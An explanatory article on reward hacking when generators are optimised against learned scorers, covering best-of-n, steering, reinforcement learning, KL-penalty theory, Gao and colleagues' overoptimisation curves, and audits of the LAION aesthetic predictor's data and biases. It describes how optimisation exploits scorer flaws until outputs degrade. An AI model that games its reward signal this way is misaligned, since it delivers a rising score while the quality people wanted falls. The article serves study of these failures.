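# Risks of optimising a generator against learned scorers: reward hacking with aesthetic and grammaticality models

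## Generators, learned scorers and what optimisation does to a score

A generator is a machine-learning model that produces images or text, usually by sampling at random in response to a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image, and the language models behind chatbots. A learned scorer is a separate model, trained on people's judgements, that gives each new output a number representing its quality. Some scorers predict how much people will like an image, and others estimate the probability that a sentence is acceptable English.

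Teams build scorers because human judgement is slow and expensive. Once a team has a scorer, an obvious next step is to optimise a generator against it, which means changing the generator, or the way it samples, so that its outputs score higher. The score usually goes up, and at first the outputs often get better too. If the optimisation continues, the score can keep rising while the pictures all start to look alike or stop matching their prompts, or while the sentences stop making sense. Engineers call a scorer used this way a reward model, and the failure reward hacking.

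The base model is the generator before any optimisation. The intended quality is what people wanted more of when they chose the scorer. It can't be computed directly, so people use the scorer as an approximation. Theoretical papers often call the intended quality the "true" or "gold" reward and the scorer the "proxy".

### Four ways of joining a scorer to a generator

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the generator unchanged. A program draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also consider a softer version, in which the program picks among the n at random with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each score, so a high-scoring output is likely but not certain to be chosen. Selecting by score risks what economists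 call the winner's curse. The winning bidder in an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of a thousand outputs tends to be one that the scorer overrated. Soft selection depends less on the single highest score, though *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit from it in robot control.

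Steering applies the scorer while the output is still being generated. It suits diffusion models and similar models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image in small steps. At each step, the sampler can predict the finished image, score the prediction, and adjust the partial image in the direction that raises the score. It can also run many partial images in parallel, dropping those whose predictions score poorly and copying those whose predictions score well. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) describes both variants. The generator's weights never change, so a user can switch the steering off or change the scorer between images.

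Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. The generator produces a batch of outputs, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with each new batch. The algorithm needs only the scores from the scorer. PPO and GRPO are widely used algorithms of this kind for language models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists DDPO and Flow-GRPO among the versions for image generators.

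The fourth method uses the scorer's gradient. Most scorers are neural networks, so the score has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the score. Training can pass this gradient back through the picture and into the generator's weights, as ReFL and DRaFT do. Each output then provides a direction for improvement as well as a score, which makes training efficient. Direct access to the gradient may also make reward hacking more likely, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues attribute to the developers of a reinforcement-learning alternative.

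Gradient methods are hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts. Sargood and colleagues avoid this problem by using a language model that produces continuous vectors and rounds them to words at the end. They steer it with scorers that include a grammaticality classifier.

### Reward hacking, drift and collapse

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking, which it describes as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A scorer and an intended quality form a hackable pair if there are two generators such that the second has a higher mean score than the first but a lower mean quality. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and increasing the mean score can never lower mean quality.

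They illustrate this with a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the missing kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the rooms that count. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would prefer the clean bedroom and kitchen.

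That robot follows a fixed plan, but generators sample at random, and the result for random behaviour is much worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. This is because a generator's mean score and mean quality are both linear functions of the probabilities it gives to its outputs. Unless one function is constant or both point in exactly the same direction, some shift of probability raises one and lowers the other. Practically every learned scorer is therefore hackable in this sense. The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a pair counts as hackable if harm is possible, whether or not a particular training run would cause it.

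*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical threshold for reward hacking. It starts from the observation that people trust a scorer because it agrees fairly well with the intended quality, or true reward, on the outputs they have seen. It therefore defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. Over-optimisation begins earlier, as soon as further gains in score start to lower the true reward, even if the generator is still better than it was at the outset.

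*AI Finds A Way* (2026) also distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward signal from hacks that exploit a loosely constrained environment, such as a simulator with a bug. With aesthetic and grammaticality scorers, the flaw is in the reward signal.

Distribution drift is any shift in the outputs away from what the base model would produce. Collapse is a loss of variety, and in the extreme case the generator gives the same output for every prompt. A generator can drift without collapsing if, for example, it switches from photographs to oil paintings but still depicts many different subjects.

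The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x, and p(x) for the probability after optimisation. Then

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words: sample from the optimised generator, work out by what factor the probability of that sample has changed since the base model, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal. A generator that has collapsed onto a single output, to which the base model gave a chance of one in a thousand, has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n the figure depends on n alone, provided that no two scores tie: it is log n − (n−1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand.

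### The tilted distribution

How much score can a generator gain for a given amount of drift? The standard way to pose the problem is to look for the distribution p that maximises

mean score under p − (1/λ) · KL(p‖p₀).

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. Near zero it makes drift so expensive that the generator stays where it was, and as it grows the score counts for more and more. Although the problem ranges over every possible distribution, it has an exact solution:

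p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(λs(x)) / Z.

Here s(x) is the score of output x, and Z is the mean of exp(λs) over the base model's outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is called the tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues write it in this form. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use λ for the penalty, so their λ is one divided by the λ here.

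The tilted distribution p maximises λ times the mean score minus KL(r‖p₀) over all candidate distributions r. For any r, this quantity equals log Z minus KL(r‖p). Log Z does not depend on r, and KL(r‖p) reaches its minimum of zero when r is p.

Nobody can sample from the exact tilt of a real generator, because Z involves every picture or text the generator could produce. Practical methods approximate it, some more closely than others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the theoretical limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful requests, and compared four methods against it. Best-of-n lay on or near the limit at every level of drift. PPO, GRPO and DPO (which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model) fell well below it, so they moved further from the base model for the same gain in score. However, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 outputs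 per prompt at the high-drift end.

All of this concerns the score. The effect on the intended quality follows from a second formula. Define the relative weight of an output as w(x) = exp(λs(x)) / Z, the factor by which tilting multiplies its probability, and write q(x) for its true quality. Then

mean quality after tilting − mean quality before = Cov(q, w),

with the covariance taken over the base model's outputs. Sargood and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues arrived at this identity at about the same time. The proof takes two lines. The mean quality under the tilt is the base model's mean of q times w, because p = p₀w. And the mean of w is one, so subtracting the old mean quality leaves exactly the covariance.

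The identity uses the covariance between quality and w, whereas people validate a scorer by comparing quality with s. The difference hardly matters under weak pressure. When λ is small, w is roughly 1 + λ(s − mean s), so the change in quality is roughly λ times the covariance between quality and score. A scorer that correlates well with people's ratings will then improve quality. Under strong pressure, the exponential form means that w is very large for a handful of top-scoring outputs and close to zero for the rest, so whether quality rises or falls depends almost entirely on that handful.

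### Three kinds of picture

Suppose a generator produces three kinds of picture: plain ones with probability 0.600, good ones with probability 0.399, and freaks with probability 0.001. The scorer gives them 5, 6 and 9, but their true qualities are 5, 7 and 1. The scorer correctly ranks good pictures above plain ones but badly overrates the freaks. On the generator's ordinary samples, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.93, which most people who build scorers would consider good.

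| Pressure λ | Plain | Good | Freak | Mean score | Mean quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 5.40 | 5.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 3.1% | 5.75 | 6.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 45.2% | 45.7% | 7.28 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 8.85 | 1.29 | 6.39 |

At λ = 1 the optimisation is a success, since good pictures have replaced plain ones and both score and quality are up. Mean quality peaks slightly earlier, at about λ = 0.95, and the generator is over-optimised from there on. Near λ = 1.45 quality drops below that of the base model, which is reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. By λ = 3 the generator produces almost only freaks, although the mean score has risen at every step.

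A one-in-a-thousand output can come to dominate because the tilt multiplies its odds. A freak scores 3 points more than a good picture, so each unit of λ multiplies the odds of a freak against a good picture by e³, or about 20. Those odds start at 1 to 399 and rise to about 1 to 20 after one unit, about even after two, and about 20 to 1 after three. Rarity is a fixed disadvantage, so this exponential growth overcomes it if λ is large enough.

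The covariance identity lets us calculate how much each kind of picture contributes to the change in mean quality. At λ = 2, the relative weights are 0.15 for plain pictures, 1.13 for good ones and 457 for freaks. The loss of plain pictures and the gain in good ones together raise mean quality by 0.47, but the freaks lower it by 2.18. The net change is −1.72, which accounts for the fall from 5.79 to 4.08. Multiplying the ordinary covariance between score and quality, 0.46, by λ would have predicted a rise of 0.92.

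An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss the problem. A tester who draws 100 pictures from the base model has a 90% chance of seeing no freak, and even with 1,000 pictures the chance is 37%. Without a freak in the sample, the scorer looks perfect because it ranks plain and good pictures correctly, and the correlation is exactly 1. The tester would then expect a mean quality of 6.86 at λ = 3, but the actual mean is 1.29. Monteiro Paes and colleagues met the statistical side of this problem when they estimated the gains of optimisation from base-model samples. Their estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, but they converged more slowly under a stronger tilt because they then depended mostly on a few high-reward samples.

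Testing the scorer again on the optimised outputs would reveal the problem. As λ increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score among the outputs generated at that λ. Khalaf and colleagues use the corresponding condition to find the best setting for soft best-of-n. In the example, the correlation is +0.93 on the base model's pictures and −0.93 on the pictures at λ = 2. However, this test requires someone to judge the new pictures, which is the labour the scorer was meant to save.

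The choice of method affects how soon freaks appear. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, because the output has only n chances to turn up. With n = 10, only about one set of pictures in a hundred contains a freak, so a good picture nearly always wins. The mean quality of the winner is 6.93, better than the tilt achieves at any pressure. It falls to 6.43 with 100 pictures and to 3.21 with 1,000. Reinforcement learning must sample a freak before it can reinforce it, which takes a few batches of ordinary size when one picture in a thousand is a freak. A method that follows the scorer's gradient does not have to sample one first, because the gradient may lead to it from an ordinary picture. That would fit the suspicion that such methods are easier to hack, though this example cannot establish whether they are.

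KL divergence is fairly insensitive to this kind of problem. It averages the logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability has grown, so a 457-fold increase counts as 6.1. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the factor itself and subtracts one. In the example, raising λ from 1 to 2 increases the KL divergence from 0.20 to 2.68 nats and the chi-squared divergence from 1.2 to 208.

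They also prove a lower bound on the change in true quality. If r is the correlation between score and quality on the base model's outputs, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, then

change in quality ≥ (1/r) · [change in score − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

with both changes measured in standard deviations of the base model's outputs. Applied to the three pictures, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.31 at λ = 1, where the true figure is 0.33. At λ = 2 it allows for a loss of up to 1.76, and the true loss is 1.72. So a correlation measured on ordinary samples is worth something, as long as the generator stays close enough to those samples for the square root to remain small. The correlation itself has to be right, however, and the tester who saw no freaks would have put it at 1 and the second term at zero.

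Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and graded it with a larger one. The base model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The rise and fall in the example also appears in well-known measurements on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to plot quality against drift. This would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters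 against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, set the base model's gold score to zero, and found that two simple curves fitted:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α governs the initial rise and β the eventual fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the base model's level at e times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues note that this curve cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope would be infinite. The best-of-n curve was tested more stringently, since they chose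 its form from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the measured gold score mainly to outputs outside the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the optimised model keeps lengthening its answers after the benefit has run out. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy, independent of quality, would not explain the downturn. Some of the optimisation would go into selecting outputs that the proxy overrated by chance, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly.

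Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so a generator could be optimised further against them before its gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare them. In their set-up, a KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early.

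The experiment used a model in place of human raters, so its curves don't measure any gap between what raters reward and what people want.

Later work has found the same overall curve but changed much of its interpretation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation. The paper also found that a quadratic in d fits about as well, which suggests that the logarithm in the formula is convenient rather than fundamental.

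Khalaf and colleagues tried to explain this shape. They present a theorem that, for best-of-n and related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases, so it either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This is useful because a curve with a single peak is easy to search, but they claim it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. A counterexample adds a fourth kind of picture to the earlier three, with a probability of one in a billion, a score of 12 and a quality of 10. Mean quality then rises, falls as the freaks take over, and rises again when the fourth kind displaces them. The theorem also requires that quality change direction at most once from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest.

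A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues also explains why the score first climbs in proportion to d. They prove that the gain in score under the ideal tilt equals the sum of the KL divergences from p to p₀ and from p₀ to p, divided by λ. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is the square root of 2σ² times the KL divergence, which is proportional to d. For other distributions, this holds only approximately. They also show that the loss from an imperfect scorer depends on the exponential of λ times the scorer's error on each output. Outputs like the freaks in the example, which the scorer overrates by 8 points, dominate such an expression.

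Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true qualities follow a bell curve, they prove that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and K is the KL divergence that the generator may spend. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A KL budget much below log M wastes information that the ratings contain, and a budget much above it invites over-optimisation.

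They tested the dependence on M with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the best-of-n setting, up to n = 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and log M for 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. √M and M accounted for only 80% and 57%. Under either logarithmic form, extra comparisons help slowly. With √log M, for example, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain in quality by a factor of about 1.4.

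## What the LAION aesthetic predictor measures

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates, on a scale of 1 to 10, how much people would like an image. Christoph Schuhmann built it in 2022 for LAION, a non-profit that makes open datasets for machine learning. LAION had collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images from the web and could use the predictor to sort them. Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that 600 million of the 2.37 billion images with English captions scored 5 or more, and that the team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on that subset. The predictor therefore influenced Stable Diffusion before anyone optimised the model against it. Researchers have since used the predictor to filter other training sets and to compare finished generators.

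### One direction in CLIP's space

The predictor first passes the image through CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". The image's position in that space, called its embedding, is a list of 768 numbers. A small network turns the embedding into a score. Only this network was trained on people's ratings, and it doesn't receive the prompt.

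The network has five layers. Neural networks normally apply a non-linear function between layers, but in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a reimplementation in a standard library of image-quality measures, those functions are switched off. A chain of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single one, so the whole network reduces to

s(x) = b + w · e(x),

where e(x) is the embedding of image x, scaled to length one, w is a fixed list of 768 weights and b is a constant. Schuhmann also tried non-linear networks. Some of them predicted the ratings slightly better, but he preferred the way the linear one ranked LAION's images, which he describes as a subjective judgement.

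Under this formula, a given change in the embedding changes the score by the same amount for every picture. The network can't learn that a soft background improves a portrait but spoils a map, unless CLIP already represents the two kinds of softness differently. Since every embedding has length one, the score depends only on the angle between e(x) and w, and is highest when the two point the same way. The highest-scoring embedding is therefore the same for every prompt, so optimising a generator for this score alone doesn't reward it for drawing different things for different prompts.

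### Three sets of ratings

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced where the predictor's ratings came from, using code repositories, LAION's announcement and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's Discord server. The training data contain 428,632 images from three collections.

About 60% of the predictor's training examples come from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a dataset that Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) assembled for research on sorting images by aesthetic preference. They took 255,530 images and their ratings from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on each other's work. Each image has an average of about 210 votes.

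Another 34% come from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of 146,372 AI-generated images. Volunteers made and rated the images in 2022 through a Discord bot. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the about 176,000 ratings, or roughly 3,000 each. According to SAC's documentation, the raters were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, probably living in the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

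The remaining 6% is LAION-Logos, 26,730 images rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann added it to help the predictor judge images that contain text. In his announcement, he gave the number of logos as 15,000, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

Schuhmann included each collection once, again because he liked the results. Each picture therefore counts once in training, whether its rating is an average of 200 votes or a single vote. AVA supplied about 99.6% of the votes but only 60% of the examples. The typical image in SAC or LAION-Logos has a single rating. If voters disagree about as much in each collection, the random error in a single rating is about 14 times as large as in an average of 210.

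### Themes, tastes and averages

More votes would reduce that error, but the three collections would still measure different things. SAC and LAION-Logos asked people how much they liked a picture. Voters on dpchallenge.com judged a photograph as an entry in a contest with a theme, such as skyscapes. According to the dataset's description, Hugging Face's *AVA*, they considered relevance to the theme as well as appeal and technique, so a good photograph could score badly if it didn't fit the theme.

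Scores from different contests are also hard to compare. According to Taylor and colleagues, Murray and colleagues found that contests on negative themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores. Suppose the average entry scores 5 in a contest on fear and 6 in one on landscapes. A photograph one point better than average then scores 6 in the first contest and 7 in the second. A model trained on these raw scores learns to rate frightening subjects a point lower, although both photographs beat their contest's average by the same margin. Subtracting each contest's average before training would remove that penalty, but it assumes that all contests attract equally good work.

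The same problem arises between collections. If SAC's volunteers rated more generously than the photographers did, the predictor would learn to score AI-generated images higher than photographs, or the reverse if they rated more harshly.

The predictor learns only from average ratings, which also hide disagreement. A picture that half the voters rate 3 and half rate 9 gets the same average as one that everyone rates 6. Murray and colleagues kept the full distribution of votes for this reason, and found that the pictures people disagreed about tended to be unconventional, for instance in their photographic technique. They warned that when ratings lack context, "it is difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model".

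In a 2025 post excerpted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), the image-generator company Krea raised a related objection to pooling different people's ratings. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator could satisfy either by learning from that person's ratings, but training on both sets produces a compromise that neither wants. Krea still considers pooled data useful where there is a right answer, as with anatomy or legible text.

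### Museum objects and paintings

To find out which images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose pictures are mostly by western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. They counted how many images scored at least 6.5, a cut-off researchers often use to select high-quality images.

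| Group | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Share | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met: European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 1.5% | 5.73 |
| Met: Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 0.2% | 5.40 |
| Met: Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 0.2% | 4.93 |
| Met: European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | under 0.01% | 4.72 |
| Met: Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 0% | 4.29 |
| WikiArt: Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 | 4.9% | 5.89 |
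| WikiArt: Realism | 10,733 | 634 | 5.9% | 5.87 |
| WikiArt: Cubism | 2,235 | 12 | 0.5% | 5.50 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% | 4.94 |
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97% | 7.09 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.51 |

Only 177 of the Met's images scored 6.5 or higher. This cut-off is extreme. By Schuhmann's figures, about one in 3,800 of LAION's English-captioned images reaches it, compared with one in 1,400 at the Met. The mix of museum works that reached it is more informative than the total. It includes 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for their prints of Japanese landscapes, together made 55 of the 177. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic work reached the threshold.

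Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, western taste. They also acknowledge that the predictor may score flat, figurative pictures higher than objects. The museum's scores by department suggest that this preference matters a great deal. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the western tradition, has the lowest median of any department, and European sculpture and decorative arts has one high score in 37,709. Both departments consist largely of objects. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings, and prints with prints, from different parts of the world.

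The medium varies less in WikiArt, and there the preference for recognisable scenes is very strong. Of the 384 pictures by Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city scenes, 376 scored above the threshold. Only one picture by Picasso did, and none by Andy Warhol or Salvador Dalí. No abstract painting reached 6. Cityscapes did best among the genres, with 12% at 6.5 or more, but that figure may depend heavily on Cortès and Blanchard. If all their pictures are in that category, the rate for everyone else's cityscapes is about 4%, similar to that for landscapes.

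Taylor and colleagues conclude that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for what the predictor measures, but their results don't quite fit that name. At the Met, European paintings reached the threshold about seven times as often as photographs, although many of the photographs are old, which may have lowered their scores. Impressionist pictures have a slightly higher median than Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints are another counterexample, since they don't look like photographs. "Conventionally attractive pictures of recognisable places and people" is a clumsier description but fits the evidence better.

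### Women, men and captions

For the LAION images themselves, Taylor and colleagues compared captions. They started from the 1.2 billion images that scored 4.5 or more and asked which words became more common among those that scored 6.5 or more. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

PMI(word) = log [share of captions with the word at 6.5+ / share of captions with the word at 4.5+].

A positive value means the word is over-represented among the top images. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest value and appeared in the most captions in the top group, 15,706. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 captions and "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20. The corresponding terms for transgender people appeared in 9, those for bisexual people in 2, and "non-binary" in none.

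The predictor doesn't take captions as input, so its scores must depend on something visible in the images that carry these words. Captions are a poor guide to what that is, because they come from the alternative text that websites attach to images, which may omit what an auditor is looking for. For example, captions mentioning Asian or African people were more common in the top group than captions mentioning Caucasian or European people, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, people seldom write that someone is white. Searching for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls.

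The top images also come from a different mix of websites. 25 web domains supply 52% of them, against 36% of the larger set, and shops and galleries used by independent artists and photographers are more prominent among those domains. Such sites may well caption pictures differently from online stores and stock-photo agencies, which could explain some of the difference in words. The counts for LGBTQ+ terms are also very small, and the audit can't show whether the predictor gives lower scores to pictures of LGBTQ+ people or to the kinds of image, such as posters and news graphics, whose captions are more likely to use those terms.

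The finding about women has some independent support. Krea's engineers reported that the predictor was strongly biased towards depictions of women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images.

### Changing one feature at a time

Xu's August 2026 audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, compares edited versions of the same image, because comparing different images leaves it unclear which difference affected the score. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in photographs of 210 real faces in six steps and left the rest of each picture unchanged, giving 1,470 images including the originals. Xu did the same with 54 faces generated by SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and scored all the images with the LAION predictor and three preference scorers, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Unlike the LAION predictor, these three also take a prompt, so Xu gave them a neutral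 one, "a photo".

On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, or about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick classification of skin types. On the real faces, the score was usually highest for the original photograph and fell when the skin was made either lighter or darker. Lighter versions scored slightly higher than darker ones, but the difference was less than a sixth as large as on the generated faces. Choosing the best of four shifted skin tone by 0.2 degrees, too small to distinguish from zero.

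Xu attributes the result on generated faces to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. That explains a difference between two generated people more easily than a difference between two versions of the same person. Perhaps SDXL's faces start out too bright or glossy, and darkening them makes them look more natural. A test on generated faces alone would have shown a large bias that was absent from the real ones.

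Xu calls the preference for the original photograph a "fidelity preference". To check that it wasn't specific to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor's penalty was 0.81 times its penalty for the skin change (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19), so the two may well be equal. But lightening a face and darkening its surroundings both create a mismatch between them, which might be what the predictor is penalising. Changing the lightness of the whole picture would separate these explanations, but Xu didn't test this. The other two controls altered the whole picture in other ways, and the predictor penalised a rotation of the colours a little and blur about six times as much as the change in skin tone.

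The other scorers were less consistent. PickScore penalised the changes in lightness and colour but gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, an error that an optimised generator could exploit. ImageReward clearly penalised only blur. HPSv2 penalised none of the changes, and Xu considers it practically insensitive to them because its scores barely moved. If those are raw scores, the small movement may reflect HPSv2's narrow scale more than a lack of sensitivity, since choosing its top-scoring image from four real-face candidates still shifted skin tone by 4.3 degrees towards lighter.

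Xu also tried to test whether the predictor scores some body shapes higher than others, by stretching and squeezing the torsos of 54 generated people. The scores again peaked at the original, but they depended on the amount of distortion rather than the width of the body. Xu draws no conclusion about body shape, because the test had measured the effect of warping the image.

Xu's findings agree with those of Taylor and colleagues more loosely than Xu suggests. Xu treats the agreement as strong support because two very different methods both suggest that the predictor responds to photographic realism. However, Xu shows that tampering with a photograph lowers its score, while Taylor and colleagues show which kinds of picture score well to begin with. A scorer could penalise tampering and still rate Picasso above Cortès. The heavy penalty for blur need not contradict Krea's complaint about blurry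 backgrounds, because Xu blurred the whole image, including faces. Contest photographers often blur a background on purpose, but a blurred subject is usually a mistake.

The two audits don't conflict over women or LGBTQ+ people either, because Xu tested neither group. A weak response to skin lightness doesn't rule out racial bias, because changing the lightness of a face doesn't change its features or hair. Xu cites a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched images of people from different groups and found that ImageReward and HPS, the earlier version of HPSv2, ranked white subjects highest. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that generators tuned to people's preferences produced faces that were more attractive, less varied, and more often young, female and light-skinned.

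### Deliberately unattractive pictures

Sometimes a user wants a picture that most people would dislike, such as a grainy photograph or a frightening face. The LAION predictor can't account for this because it doesn't receive the prompt. Preference scorers do, so they could in principle give such a picture a high score when the prompt asks for it.

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. The researchers tested whether scorers favour the picture that matches the prompt when the prompt asks for features that raters usually mark down. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four of these features each, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Several generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten version. Each scorer received the rewritten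 prompt and both pictures, and had to give the better match a higher score. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, was right in 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. HPSv2.1 was right in 57%, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP and BLIP, the general image-and-text models from which developers built several of these scorers, reached 91% and 97% without any training on people's preferences. The requested picture was the right answer in over 90% of pairs, so the percentages mostly show how often a scorer gave the higher score to an unattractive picture that the prompt had asked for. CLIP and BLIP also did better on a second measure that accounts for this imbalance. Training on preferences seems to have made the scorers worse at recognising what the prompt asked for.

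Guo and colleagues found a similar result with emotions. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the correct face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

They also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. The photographs came from AVA, the contest collection that supplied most of the LAION predictor's training data. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against a prompt that specified the effect, and on average it gave the clean picture 5.9 points more, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2 on the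 same scale, while polished AI-generated images commonly score between 10 and 15.

Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction, since the scorers' developers set out to predict what most people like. They object to letting that prediction override an explicit request. A developer could reply that most users want attractive pictures. That is a good reason to make such pictures the default, but not to ignore a prompt that asks for something else.

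Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that filtering by aesthetic score can throw out images with deliberate motion blur or softness as if these were defects. They use aesthetic and quality scores only to remove extremely poor images from the training data, never to give high-scoring images extra weight.

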